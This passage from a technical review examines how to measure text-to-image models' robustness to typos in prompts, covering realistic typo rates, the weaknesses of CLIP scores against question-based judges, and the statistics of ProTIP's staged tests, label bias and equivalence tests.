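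On the ChatGPT prompts, the CLIP score fell as the perturbation rate rose, whichever method chose the edits. Under the typo and glyph rules, at rates below 50%, three of the four search objectives lowered the score more than twice as fast as random edits did. The fourth was about as effective as random editing. On the photo captions, typos lowered the score faster than phonetic edits but more slowly than glyph edits.

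The gap between searched and random edits is further evidence that the rate alone is a poor measure of a perturbation's strength. At low rates, part of the gap probably comes from the choice of words, since a search can target "dog" while random edits sometimes change less important words like "the". At 100%, every word has a typo, so the choice of words can't explain any difference. But even random edits to every word in the captions lowered the score less than the searches did, so the particular edit within each word must matter too.

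The sweep gives the average loss of CLIP score at each perturbation rate, not a success rate. A small loss on every prompt and a large loss on a few could produce the same average. The search curves show the effect of typos selected by the search, so only the random baseline is relevant to people who make ordinary mistakes. Gao and colleagues scored the images with a different version of CLIP from the one that guided the searches, to avoid rewarding edits that only exploited errors in the first version. The two versions are similar, though, and may share some errors.

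Each combination of rule, objective and prompt collection in this sweep took about four days on one graphics processor, or roughly 96 days for all 24. Measuring a success rate requires many perturbations per prompt, so testing two or three well-chosen perturbation rates is more practical than testing eleven. Zhang and colleagues used 10% and 20%.

### Which rates are realistic

Gao and colleagues focused on rates below 50% because they considered higher ones rare in practice. They cite no measurements for this, but it seems right. Their own attacks didn't need such high rates either. When the search could stop early, its typo edits to DiffusionDB prompts, which averaged 10.6 words, had an average Levenshtein distance of 2.29. Each changed word adds at least 1 to the distance, so the search changed at most about 22% of the words.

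Measurements of misspelling in image prompts are scarce, so estimates must come from other kinds of text. Jurafsky and Martin give a range from 1–2% for careful retyping of printed text to 10–15% for web queries. Image prompts probably fall between the two. People type them quickly and informally, like queries, but Xie and colleagues found that prompts are much longer and that users edit them more within a session. When revising a prompt, a user may notice a typo or carry it into the next version.

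*PromptSet* (2024) estimates that about 1 in 8 prompts that programmers wrote for language models contains a typo. A spellchecker flagged close to 28,000 errors, and 16,989 remained after the researchers removed capitalised words and words with underscores. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that only 33–40% were real errors. The estimate is a rate per prompt, so it can't be compared directly with a share of words.

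A simple calculation connects the two kinds of rate. If each word of a 12-word prompt has the same independent chance *p* of a typo, the number of typos follows a binomial distribution:

| Chance of a typo per word | No typo | One typo | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.6% | 10.7% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 78.5% | 19.2% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 54.0% | 34.1% | 11.8% |
| 10% | 28.2% | 37.7% | 34.1% |
| 15% | 14.2% | 30.1% | 55.7% |

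Even at 15%, only about 1 prompt in 1,500 would have typos in more than half its words. Heavily garbled prompts are probably more common than this in practice, because some people type much worse than others. Still, changing one or two words is enough to represent most prompts of this length from a reasonably careful user.

Recent tests of language models often use higher rates. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) simulates a careless typist who misspells roughly 1 word in 5. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* uses nominal rates of 25%, 33% and 50%. High rates are useful for a stress test because they make differences between models easier to detect, but we learn little from them about the typical user.

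DiffusionDB could provide a much better estimate of the error rate in image prompts. A researcher could run a spellchecker over a random sample and check the flagged words by hand. The hand check is essential because these prompts are full of names, such as "artstation" and "greg rutkowski", that a dictionary would reject. The spellchecker would also miss typos that happen to spell another word. Jurafsky and Martin cite studies in which these made up 25–40% of spelling errors, so the true error rate could be 1.3 to 1.7 times the rate found with this method.

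With such an estimate, the experimenter could measure the success rate separately for one and two changed words and weight the results by how often each case occurs. Suppose a model's success rate on the dog prompt is 90% with one typo and 80% with two or more. For a user who misspells 2% of words, typos would harm about 2.4% of attempts at this prompt (19.2% × 10% + 2.3% × 20%). For a user who misspells 10% of words, they would harm about 10.6%.

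## Scoring whether an image still matches the prompt

Testing 400 perturbations of one prompt with 20 images each produces 8,000 images. At ten seconds per image, a person would need about 22 hours to judge them, and a study may cover dozens of prompts. Experimenters therefore use a program to judge the images, and its mistakes affect the measured success rate.

### The CLIP score

Zhang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both use the CLIP score. With *T* for CLIP's text encoder and *V* for its image encoder, the score of an image *y* for a prompt *x* is

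CLIPScore(*x*, *y*) = max(100 · cos(*T*(*x*), *V*(*y*)), 0)

The scale runs from 0 to 100, but real scores fall only in the lower part. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues introduced the measure in *CLIPScore* (2021) and generally saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, which would be 0 to 40 here. They multiplied the cosine by 2.5 instead of 100, so a score of 28 in a robustness paper corresponds to 0.70 on the original scale. In Gao and colleagues' attack experiments, images averaged 25 to 29 for clean prompts, depending on the prompt collection, and 19 to 27 for attacked prompts.

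Both teams score the images from a perturbed prompt *x*′ against the *original* prompt *x*. Someone who types "bll" wants a ball, so the original prompt describes what the picture should show. Scoring against the perturbed text could also hide errors, because CLIP's text encoder would process the same garbled word as Stable Diffusion's encoder and might make the same mistake. Keeping the text fixed also means any difference between the two sets of scores must come from the images.

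### What Hessel and colleagues tested

Zhang and colleagues defend their choice partly by citing Hessel and colleagues, who found that the score agrees well with human judgement. But that finding concerns captions for existing pictures, mostly photographs, not images generated from a prompt.

One test used about 17,000 expert ratings of captions on a scale from 1 to 4. The rank correlation between the CLIP score and the ratings was 0.512, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best earlier measure reached 0.501 and needed human-written captions for comparison. In another test, the team used 250 of their own photographs, never posted online, and had two programs caption each one. The CLIP score picked the caption that most of the three raters preferred in 86% of cases, compared with 93% agreement among the raters.

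The test closest to a damaging typo used captions with one wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher in 87% of 32,000 pairs. This suggests the score would usually detect a missing ball but would be wrong on some individual images.

These pairwise tests compare captions for a single picture, whereas a robustness test compares pictures generated for the same prompt. Generated pictures can also contain errors that are rare in photographs, such as a red dog with a white ball. The caption results are therefore a reason to try the CLIP score on generated images, but they can't show that it works on them.

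### Where the CLIP score fails

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 automatic measures with human ratings of 2,400 generated images. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and methods of the same period, so they resemble those in the two main robustness papers. The table gives rank correlations for six of the eight kinds of prompt.

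| What the prompt tests | CLIP score | VQAScore | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.282 | 0.678 | 0.772 (DA Score) |
| Texture | 0.535 | 0.701 | 0.734 (ImageReward) |
| Number of objects | 0.223 | 0.473 | 0.526 (TIFA) |
| Position in the picture plane | 0.369 | 0.533 | 0.533 (VQAScore) |
| Position in depth | 0.315 | 0.339 | 0.427 (DSG) |
| Complex prompts | 0.276 | 0.638 | 0.638 (VQAScore) |

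The CLIP score is weakest at judging counts, and nearly as weak at judging whether the model gave each object the right colour. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to CLIP's training, which matched whole captions to whole images. A measure trained this way behaves much like a *bag of words*, in that it registers which words fit the picture but largely ignores how the words relate to each other. "A white dog with a red ball" and "a red dog with a white ball" contain the same words, so the CLIP score may barely distinguish the two pictures.

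Ramos and colleagues report correlations of 0.168, 0.300 and 0.057 between CLIP scores and human ratings on three collections of images. These figures probably understate how well the CLIP score works in perturbation tests, because each correlation pools images from many prompts. CLIP scores depend partly on the prompt itself. In Gao and colleagues' results, the average score for unperturbed prompts differs by 4 points between prompt collections. Such differences lower a pooled correlation, but they cancel out when one compares two sets of images for the same prompt.

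Using more images also averages out random errors in the score, but it doesn't help with mistakes in the images that the score doesn't register at all. If a typo in "red" makes the model swap the colours of the dog and the ball, the CLIP score might not reflect the swap, whether there are 20 images or 2,000. The success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured with the CLIP score may therefore be too high for typos that affect colours or numbers. They acknowledge that the score is imperfect and point out that their method also works with other measures, since their statistics require only a number for each image.

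### One CLIP to attack, another to evaluate

A search for damaging typos can also make harmless typos look damaging, because it selects typos by their scores. Suppose five typos are equally harmless and their average scores differ only by chance. The lowest of the five will typically be about 1.2 standard deviations below the true average, so the typo that the search keeps will appear to have done damage.

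This is why Gao and colleagues used one version of CLIP for the search (ViT-L/14) and another for the evaluation (ViT-L/14-336, which takes larger images). A scoring model with a different design and training data would be a stricter check. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses such a check for generators that learn from feedback on their own images. It reports scores from Qwen3-VL-8B next to those from InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions.

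A second judge can't correct for unlucky seeds, however. If the search happened to draw bad seeds for one typo, any competent judge will give those images low scores. The experimenter also has to generate new images for the chosen typo with new seeds. Sampling typos at random avoids this problem because it doesn't select them by their scores.

### Detectors and questions

An object detector locates objects of known kinds in an image. GenEval, a widely used benchmark for image generators, evaluates images with a detector called Mask2Former. For the dog prompt, a detector could check that there is exactly one dog and one ball, which the CLIP score does badly. But it can only find the kinds of object it was trained on, and it can't detect whether the dog is playing. An ordinary image classifier is cruder still, since it would accept almost any picture of a dog. The newer GenEval 2 instead uses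 a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to answer questions about the images.

*TIFA* (2023) made this approach popular with a collection of 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. A language model turns the prompt into questions with expected answers, a second model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match. The dog prompt might give seven questions:

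- Is there a dog, and is it white?
- Is there a ball, and is it red?
- Is there grass, and is it green?
- Is the dog playing with the ball?

A picture that lacks only the ball fails three of the seven questions and scores 57%. The experimenter can also see from the failed questions whether a typo in "ball" affected the ball or something else. The questions must come from the original prompt, and the experimenter can write them once, correct them by hand and reuse them for every perturbation.

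VQAScore is the model's probability of answering "yes" to a single question about the whole prompt. This keeps the context together but can miss details. Ramos and colleagues compared both approaches using the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings on the three collections. Only the CLIP score uses a different, older model.

| Measure | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
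|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| DSG (separate questions, yes or no) | 0.437 | 0.610 | 0.489 |
| Soft-TIFA (separate questions, probabilities) | 0.418 | 0.667 | 0.528 |
| VQAScore (one question) | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| DEPICT (both approaches combined) | 0.630 | 0.691 | 0.607 |

All four question-based measures match human ratings much better than the CLIP score does. Neither approach is best in every case, which fits the mixed results of Kasaei and colleagues. The human-rated collections date from 2023 and 2024, so the table doesn't show how well the measures work on the newest generators, whose mistakes may be subtler.

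DSG and Soft-TIFA, which split a prompt into separate questions, can misjudge prompts with "no" or "without" because they expect the answer "yes" to every question. For "a dog without a collar", they would penalise a correct picture because the answer to "Is there a collar?" is "no". On a test of picking the right caption out of four, many of them with negations, Soft-TIFA was right 19% of the time, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

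DEPICT, the measure that Ramos and colleagues propose, puts each question to the model twice, once with the image and once with only the prompt. It then scores how well the answers agree:

*a* = *p*(yes | image) · *p*(yes | prompt) + *p*(no | image) · *p*(no | prompt)

Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.95 from the prompt and 0.90 from a picture of a dog without a collar. The agreement is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86, while scoring only the probability of "yes" would give 0.10. DEPICT gives little weight to questions the prompt doesn't answer, then averages the result with a score like VQAScore. It reached 87% on the negation test, but VQAScore alone reached 85%, so the simpler measure may be good enough for a typical set of prompts.

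The choice of vision-language model also matters. When Ramos and colleagues replaced the model behind VQAScore with a newer one, its correlation rose by 0.075 on GenAI-Bench and 0.124 on RichHF but fell by 0.037 on TIFA160. An experimenter who changes the scoring model during a study could mistake the resulting change in scores for a change in the generator.

### Model judges and human raters

A vision-language model can also grade an image against written criteria, as a human rater would. Most of the evidence on current generators concerns this kind of judge, and its agreement with human raters varies widely.

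The highest correlations between model judges and human experts come from *GUI-GenBench* (2026), which tests generated pictures of software interfaces. They were at least 0.957 for each of five generators, including Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1, measured against the average of four experts. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), which covers a wider range of tasks, the rank correlation for relevance to the prompt was 0.70, about as high as between two people, but the judge was too lenient about visual defects such as unreadable text. *GenExam* (2025) also found low average errors when it compared a model judge with five experts on 250 images from GPT-Image-1.

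Automatic scores agree less with people's ratings when the question is a matter of taste or culture. *CulturalFrames* (2025) tested whether images meet cultural expectations, and the best automatic measure correlated at only 0.31 with people's overall ratings. Two people's ratings correlated at only 0.42 with each other, so much of the difficulty comes from the question itself. Specific questions seem to do better. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 91% of 120 images about whether an unwanted concept was absent. When the judge and people rated how well images matched the prompt on a five-point scale, their ratings correlated at 0.71. Percentage agreement and correlation aren't directly comparable, but "Is there a red ball?" is probably a more reliable question for a robustness test than "How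 well does this match?"

Human ratings remain the standard for judging the other methods, which are meant to predict them. Raters should see only the original prompt and not know which images came from a perturbed one, because a rater who expects damage is more likely to find it. People don't have time to rate every image. Hessel and colleagues used the CLIP score to rate about 4,000 image-caption pairs per minute on one consumer graphics card, a rate that would cover the 8,000 images in two minutes. A sensible approach is to have a question-based judge score all the images and people check a sample. The CLIP score can serve as a second measure and allow comparison with older results.

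### "Acceptable" and "unchanged"

Judging whether an image still matches the prompt requires a standard to compare its score with. The acceptable-image rate uses a fixed standard to judge whether the image is acceptable, while the success rate uses the model's own images from the clean prompt to judge whether the result is unchanged.

A model that can't draw what the clean prompt asks for may look robust under the "unchanged" standard. In this invented example, both models draw the dog and the grass correctly, and the typo is "bll".

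| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt: images with a red ball | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Perturbed prompt: images with a red ball | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Average CLIP score, clean → perturbed | 23 → 23 | 29 → 25 |
| Verdict under "unchanged" | Harmless | Harmful |
| Acceptable images with the typo | 0% | 40% |

Model C never draws the ball, so misspelling "ball" can't make its pictures worse. Model D draws the ball more often with the typo than Model C does without it, yet the typo is judged harmful only for Model D. A paper should therefore report the acceptable-image rate on the clean prompt beside every success rate. It should give this rate for each prompt, because a model with a good average can still fail every time on a few prompts.

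The "unchanged" standard can also be too strict. With enough images, a test can detect a fall in the average score from 29.0 to 28.8, even if every picture still shows everything the user asked for.

The "unchanged" standard, on the other hand, is less sensitive to a biased judge. *GUI-GenBench* cautions that a judge's scores can correlate highly with people's scores without matching them. A judge that gives every image one point too many correlates perfectly with people, but it will pass images that they would fail. Under the "unchanged" standard, the extra point is in the scores for both sets of images and cancels out.

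### Fixing the threshold before the run

The "acceptable" standard needs a threshold, and a single CLIP score is a poor choice. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, images generated from DiffusionDB prompts with damaging typos averaged 24.9 under one search objective, while images generated from unaltered photo captions averaged 25.0. A threshold of 25 would reject roughly half of the images from the unaltered captions and accept roughly half of the images from the prompts with typos.

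The scores also lie close together, so a small change in the threshold can change many verdicts. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 2, raising the threshold from 26 to 27 lowers the pass rate from 84% to 69%. An experimenter who picks the threshold after seeing the results can therefore make a model look much better or worse. Kasaei and colleagues found that question-based scores tend to cluster near 1, which makes good images hard to rank but should make the pass rate less sensitive to the threshold.

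To fix the threshold in advance:

1. Write down what an acceptable image must show for each prompt.
2. Generate about 200 trial images from clean and perturbed prompts, including some badly garbled ones so that there are enough failures. Keep these images out of the main run.
3. Have at least two people label each image as acceptable or not, and record how often they disagree.
4. Use half of the labelled images to choose the threshold that best matches the labels, and the other half to check it.
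5. Record the judge's version, its questions and the threshold, and don't change them during the run.

The usual measure for the check is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of good images that the judge accepts and the share of bad images that it rejects. Plain accuracy can mislead because a judge that accepts every image is 90% accurate when 90% of the images are good, although its balanced accuracy is only 50%. *Blending Concepts* (2026), a benchmark of visual metaphors, used balanced accuracy to compare two model judges with five annotators on 200 images. It also repeated the whole evaluation with the second judge to see whether the ranking of the generators changed.

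A sample of this size gives only a rough check. If the second half contains 50 good and 50 bad images and the judge classifies 90% of each group correctly, both accuracy figures have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

The same labels make it possible to correct the acceptable-image rate. If the judge accepts a share *t* of the good images and a share *f* of the bad ones, and the true rate is *p*, the measured rate *q* will be

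*q* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose that *t* is 95% and *f* is 20%, and that a typo lowers the true rate from 90% to 40%. The measured rate falls only from 87.5% to 50%, which understates the drop by a quarter. The formula recovers the true rates, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on clean and perturbed prompts. Those error rates may differ, because a typo can produce strange images that the judge scores less accurately. The experimenter should therefore calculate *t* and *f* separately for the two kinds of prompt, which will probably require more than 200 labels.

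## Testing whether one perturbation changed the images

Suppose 12 images from the clean dog prompt have an average CLIP score of 30.0, and 12 images from the prompt with "bll" average 28.6. The typo may have lowered the scores, or the difference may be due to the random seeds. ProTIP uses a statistical test to decide, then labels the perturbation harmful or harmless and uses that label to calculate the success rate.

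### A one-sided test

Zhang and colleagues' *null hypothesis* is that the two sets of scores don't differ, and their alternative is that the images from the perturbed prompt score lower. The test is one-sided, so a typo that raises the scores counts as harmless.

The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a drop at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. If it is small enough, the experimenter rejects the null hypothesis and labels the typo harmful. With *n* images from each prompt, average scores *c̄* (clean) and *c̄*′ (perturbed), and a standard deviation *s* in each set, the drop can be expressed in units of its own standard error:

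*z* = (*c̄* − *c̄*′) / (*s*√(2/*n*))

In a single test at the 5% level, the typo counts as harmful if *z* is above 1.645, because chance alone produces a value that high about 5% of the time.

The test can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* occurs when the test labels a typo harmful even though the typo had no effect. The experimenter sets the probability of this error, here at 5%. A *missed harm* occurs when the test labels a typo harmless even though the typo lowered the scores. The probability of a missed harm depends on the size of the drop and the number of images. The test's *power* is its chance of detecting a drop of a given size, so a test with 70% power misses 30% of such drops.

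ProTIP can use various tests for this step. The t-test compares averages and allows for the uncertainty in *s*, while the U-test compares ranks and doesn't require normally distributed scores. When Zhang and colleagues checked their method's accuracy with larger sets of images, they used the t-test if the scores were normally distributed and the U-test otherwise.

They give two reasons for testing scores instead of the images themselves. The first is that standard two-sample tests work poorly on data with as many dimensions as an image has. The second is that measures of the distance between distributions, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, are not tests. The second reason is weak, because an experimenter can turn any distance into a test by shuffling the data between the groups. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, the paper they cite for the maximum mean discrepancy, uses it in a test. A better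 reason for testing scores is that a general distance would also pick up harmless changes, such as more pictures in which the dog faces left.

### Testing in stages

Generating images takes the most compute, so it makes sense to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But checking after each of five batches against the same limit of 1.645 raises the overall false-alarm rate from 5% to about 13%, because every check is another chance for a false alarm.

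A *group sequential design* avoids this by setting a stricter limit at each look, so that the false alarms from all the looks add up to 5%. Zhang and colleagues generated their limits with rpact, a software package for clinical trials. They chose a Pocock-type spending function, which determines how much of the 5% is available once a fraction *t* of the images is in:

α(*t*) = 0.05 · ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*t*)

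At the first of five evenly spaced looks, *t* is 0.2 and the formula gives 1.48%. The same formula, with 0.30 in place of 0.05, spreads the allowed chance of missing a harm over the looks. The resulting design has 70% power to detect a drop of half a standard deviation.

| Look | Images per prompt so far | Harmful if *z* is at least | Harmless if *z* is at most | False alarms allowed so far | Chance of having detected a drop of half a standard deviation |
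|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.176 | −0.145 | 1.5% | 17% |
| 2 | 24 | 2.144 | 0.511 | 2.6% | 36% |
| 3 | 35 | 2.113 | 1.027 | 3.5% | 53% |
| 4 | 47 | 2.090 | 1.497 | 4.3% | 65% |
| 5 | 59 | 2.071 | any lower value | 5.0% | 70% |

If *z* reaches the upper limit, the experimenter stops and labels the typo harmful. If *z* is at or below the lower limit, they stop for *futility* (further images are unlikely to reveal a drop) and label the typo harmless. If *z* is between the limits, they generate another batch from each prompt. The design requires 11.8 images per prompt at each look, and Zhang and colleagues use batches of 12 in the example settings published with their code.

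In the "bll" example, assume a standard deviation of 2. At look one,

*z* = (30.0 − 28.6) / (2√(2/12)) ≈ 1.71

A single test would have labelled the typo harmful, but the staged test requires 2.176, so the experimenter continues. If the averages are still the same after the second batch,

*z* = (30.0 − 28.6) / (2√(2/24)) ≈ 2.42

This is above 2.144, so the typo is harmful. The drop hasn't changed, but with twice as many images, chance is less likely to produce a drop this large. A t-test is slightly stricter with so few images. At the first look, it requires a drop of 0.96 standard deviations instead of the 0.90 required by the normal curve. At the second look, it requires only 0.64, and the drop here is 0.7, so the result is the same.

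Anyone who reimplements the method should take the limits from the appendix, which gives the correct p-value levels, from 0.0148 at the first look to 0.0192 at the fifth. The main text instead compares the p-value at each look with the *cumulative* false-alarm rate, which would accept any p-value below 0.05 at the last look and push the total false-alarm rate above 5%. The appendix's levels keep that rate at 5% even if the experimenter ignores the lower limits and continues, so stopping at the lower limits makes it slightly less than 5%.

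A power of 70% is rather low, and many fields aim for 80% or 90%. Most missed drops result from stopping early. If the true drop is half a standard deviation, the test stops for futility at one of the first four looks 26% of the time and fails to detect the drop at the last look another 4% of the time. Raising the power of a single test from 70% to 90% would take about 1.8 times as many images.

### What early stopping saved

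According to the appendix, the staged test needs an average of 45 images across both prompts if the typo has no effect, and 61 if it causes a drop of half a standard deviation. A single test with the same error rates needs 77, and a staged test that runs to the end needs 118.

Zhang and colleagues report results for 400 perturbations of one prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5, at a 10% perturbation rate. The test labelled 347 of them harmless, 246 at the first look. It assigned 97% of the harmless labels and 68% of the harmful ones before the last look.

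These counts imply that early stopping saved between 55% and 70% of the images needed for five full batches per perturbation. That comparison overstates the saving, because someone who planned only one test would need just 77 images. Compared with that test, the saving is between 30% and 55%. This prompt was also an easy case, since on average over 36 prompts, only 121 of the 400 perturbations stopped for futility at the first look.

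### What a harmless label leaves open

A harmless label means that the test didn't find a drop, but there could still be one. Suppose *z* is −0.2 at the first look. With a standard deviation of 2, the perturbed images scored about 0.16 points higher than the clean ones, so the typo gets a harmless label. But the standard error is 0.82 points, so the data are compatible with a true drop of up to 1.2 points (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). These 24 images therefore can't rule out a 1-point drop, which the design is supposed to detect.

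Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, also say of their own test that a failure to reject doesn't imply that the two distributions are identical. Any change to a prompt probably changes the distribution at least slightly. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked the language model Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two wordings that they considered equivalent. Of the 168,700 answers to each wording, 87.0% were yes for one and 94.8% for the other. With only 200 answers per wording, a test for equality would detect that gap about 80% of the time.

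If every typo shifts the scores at least slightly, the label depends on how many images the experimenter generates. At ProTIP's error rates, a single test needs about 38 images per prompt to detect a drop of 0.5 standard deviations and about 940 to detect a drop of 0.1. A laboratory that generates 1,000 images per typo will therefore measure a lower success rate than one that generates 59, even with the same model and typos. A success rate should be reported with the number of images per prompt and the size of drop the test was designed to detect.

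The t-test also compares only average scores, so it can miss harm that leaves the average unchanged. Suppose the clean prompt always gives images that score about 28. With a typo, half the images score 31, and the other half leave out the ball and score 25. The average is still 28, so the test will usually show no significant difference.

Rauba and colleagues use a test that could detect this. Adapted to images, it would work as follows:

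1. Generate *k* images from each prompt and turn every image into a vector.
2. Measure the similarity between each pair of clean images, and between each clean image and each perturbed one.
3. Calculate how far these two sets of similarities differ. The authors use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which responds to the spread of the values as well as their average.
4. Shuffle all 2*k* images into two random groups, repeat steps 2 and 3, and do this *B* times.
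5. Calculate p = (1 + *m*)/(1 + *B*), where *m* is the number of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one.

The shuffling needs no new images and no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But this test checks for any change in the pictures, so it would also flag a typo that turns photographs into equally accurate watercolours. The one-sided test on scores seems better for measuring harm, provided the experimenter also compares the share of acceptable images. In the example with the lost balls, that share would fall from nearly 100% to about 50%.

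### The bias from wrong labels

Even when the labels have the error rates that the design promises, the share of harmless labels is a biased estimate of the success rate. Let *R* be the true share of harmless typos, and suppose that every harmful typo lowers the scores by exactly half a standard deviation. The test correctly labels 95% of the harmless typos and wrongly labels 30% of the harmful ones as harmless, so the expected measured share is

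*M* = 0.95*R* + 0.30(1 − *R*) = 0.30 + 0.65*R*

The last column of the table shows the same calculation for drops of a full standard deviation. By a rough estimate, the test would miss only about 1% of these.

| True share of harmless typos | Measured, if each harm is half a standard deviation | Measured, if each harm is a full standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 85.6% |
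| 80% | 82% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 48% |

When harms are the size assumed in the test's design, the measured share is too low for very robust prompts and too high for fragile ones. The two errors cancel out when the true share is about 86%.

Drawing more perturbations does not help, because the estimate converges on *M* rather than the true success rate. If the verification target is 60%, a prompt with a true success rate of 50% will eventually pass, because its measured share is 62.5%. If the target is 96%, even a model that typos never harm will almost certainly fail.

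If the sizes of the harms were known, the experimenter could correct the result by solving for *R*. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the measured share was 347 of 400, or 86.75%. The corrected figure is 87% if every harm is half a standard deviation and 91% if every harm is a full one. Real typos cause drops of many sizes, including small ones that the test nearly always misses, so no single correction is right. A range like this one is still worth publishing.

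A stricter limit for each test doesn't solve the problem either. The framework of Rauba and colleagues can control false alarms across many perturbations, which is useful for making a reliable list of harmful typos. But when estimating the share of typos that are harmful, a stricter limit mostly replaces false alarms with missed harm. Generating more images per typo reduces missed harm, but 5% of the harmless typos will still get the wrong label, and smaller and smaller drops will count as harmful.

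### Reusing the clean images

The test compares each perturbed prompt with the same clean prompt. Generating a new clean set for each of 400 typos could take up to 23,600 extra images, so a researcher might instead generate 59 clean images once and reuse them. Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they did this, either in the paper or in their code's instructions.

Reusing the clean set makes the labels dependent on one another, because a chance error in its score shifts every comparison in the same direction. If the clean set happens to score too high, for example, every typo looks worse than it is. When the clean and perturbed sets are the same size, the *z* values of any two harmless typos have a correlation of 0.5.

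The effect can be large. The table shows the results for 400 harmless typos in a single test at the 5% level, depending on how representative the shared clean set happened to be.

| Average score of the clean set | Chance of a false alarm per typo | Expected false alarms in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error too low | 0.04% | 0 |
| Exactly right | 1.0% | 4 |
| One standard error too high | 9.2% | 37 |
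| Two standard errors too high | 37% | 149 |

Averaged over all possible clean sets, the rate is still 5%. But an experimenter has only one clean set for each prompt, so they may measure a success rate of 99% or 63% for a prompt that no typo harms. Testing more typos can't fix this, because they are all compared with the same clean set.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Zhang and colleagues reused the same clean images across tests. Under their design, the test of a typo with no effect has a 44% chance of stopping for futility at the first look. If none of the 400 typos had an effect and the tests were independent, about 177 tests would have stopped there, give or take 10, but 246 did. A shared set of clean images whose first batch scored half a standard error too low would easily explain the excess. However, tests of typos that slightly raised the scores would also have stopped early,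 so the count doesn't prove that the images were reused.

A large shared clean set reduces the correlation between two harmless typos' *z* values and takes little extra compute. With *m* clean images and *n* perturbed ones per typo, the correlation is *n*/(*m* + *n*), so using 600 clean images and 59 perturbed ones lowers it from 0.5 to 0.09. The standard error also falls, to *s*√(1/*m* + 1/*n*), which makes the test more likely to detect harm. The limits for the five looks would need recalculating, because they were calculated with rpact for groups of equal size.

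Using the same seeds for the clean and perturbed prompts can also create dependence, because the two images from each seed will probably tend to score high or low together. The two-sample formula then overstates the standard error, so the test misses more harm. A paired test uses the difference in score for each seed, so it benefits from this dependence. A correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores roughly halves the number of images needed.

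A similar problem arises when an experimenter skips the individual labels and pools images from many typos to test whether typos lower scores in general. Images from "bll" share whatever effect "bll" has, so 20 of them are not 20 independent pieces of evidence about typos. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied the same structure in surveys where language models play the respondents. They show that two standard tests, the sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, are invalid when the design includes realistic variations in wording, and they propose a valid permutation test. For images, a simple precaution is to average the scores for each typo and treat each average as one observation.

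### Equivalence tests

ProTIP assumes that a typo is harmless until the images show otherwise. An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter first chooses a margin δ, the largest drop that doesn't matter, and the null hypothesis is that the true drop is at least δ. Only data that make such a drop implausible can earn the typo a harmless label. Because a rise in the score does no harm, a one-sided version is enough, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. In a single test at the 5% level, the typo is harmless if

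(*c̄* − *c̄*′) + 1.645 · *s*√(2/*n*) < δ

With a standard deviation of 2, a margin of 1 point and 59 images per prompt, the observed drop must be below about 0.4 points. With 12 images per prompt, the perturbed images would have to score at least 0.34 points *higher* than the clean ones. Many of the typos that ProTIP labels harmless at its first look wouldn't meet this standard.

If the experimenter also keeps the ordinary test for harm, some typos will fail both tests and remain undecided. In an invented run with 280 typos shown to be harmless, 50 shown to be harmful and 70 undecided, the success rate is between 70% and 87.5%, apart from errors in the labels. A range is less convenient than a single number, but it doesn't count missing evidence as robustness. The equivalence test requires a moderate number of images. For a typo with no effect and a margin of half a standard deviation, a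 single test with 70% power needs 38 images per prompt, the same number as the ordinary test.

A typo occasionally passes both tests because its drop is real but smaller than the margin. It should count as harmless, because otherwise the success rate would again fall as the number of images grows.

The hard part is choosing δ. Acharyya and colleagues suggest using rewordings accepted as equivalent to the original query to define normal variation. Their test estimates how often the model answers yes to each rewording and rejects a new query only if its yes rate is far from all of theirs. Their analysis covers yes-or-no responses, so it would suit a judge that labels each image acceptable or not. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses a related idea for language models, testing whether a perturbation has a larger effect than a baseline perturbation.

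This approach could be too lenient for image generators. *MetaLogic* found that even rewordings often lead to mismatched pictures, so a typo could ruin the picture and still do no worse than a rewording. It would be safer to base the margin on human judgement, for example by measuring how far the average score falls when one more picture in ten loses something the prompt named. The experimenter should do this on trial images and fix δ before the main run.

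Early stopping can work without a hypothesis test. *Optimal stopping*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces a tool for testing language models that stops sampling when the interval around an estimate is narrow enough or has stopped changing. In the institute's trials, the tool saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, although the savings would have been smaller if fewer runs had been planned. To test a typo this way, an evaluator would keep generating images until the interval for the drop in score was narrower than, say, 1 point, and only then compare the interval with the margin. This would avoid labelling a typo harmless just because its first 12 images happened to score well.

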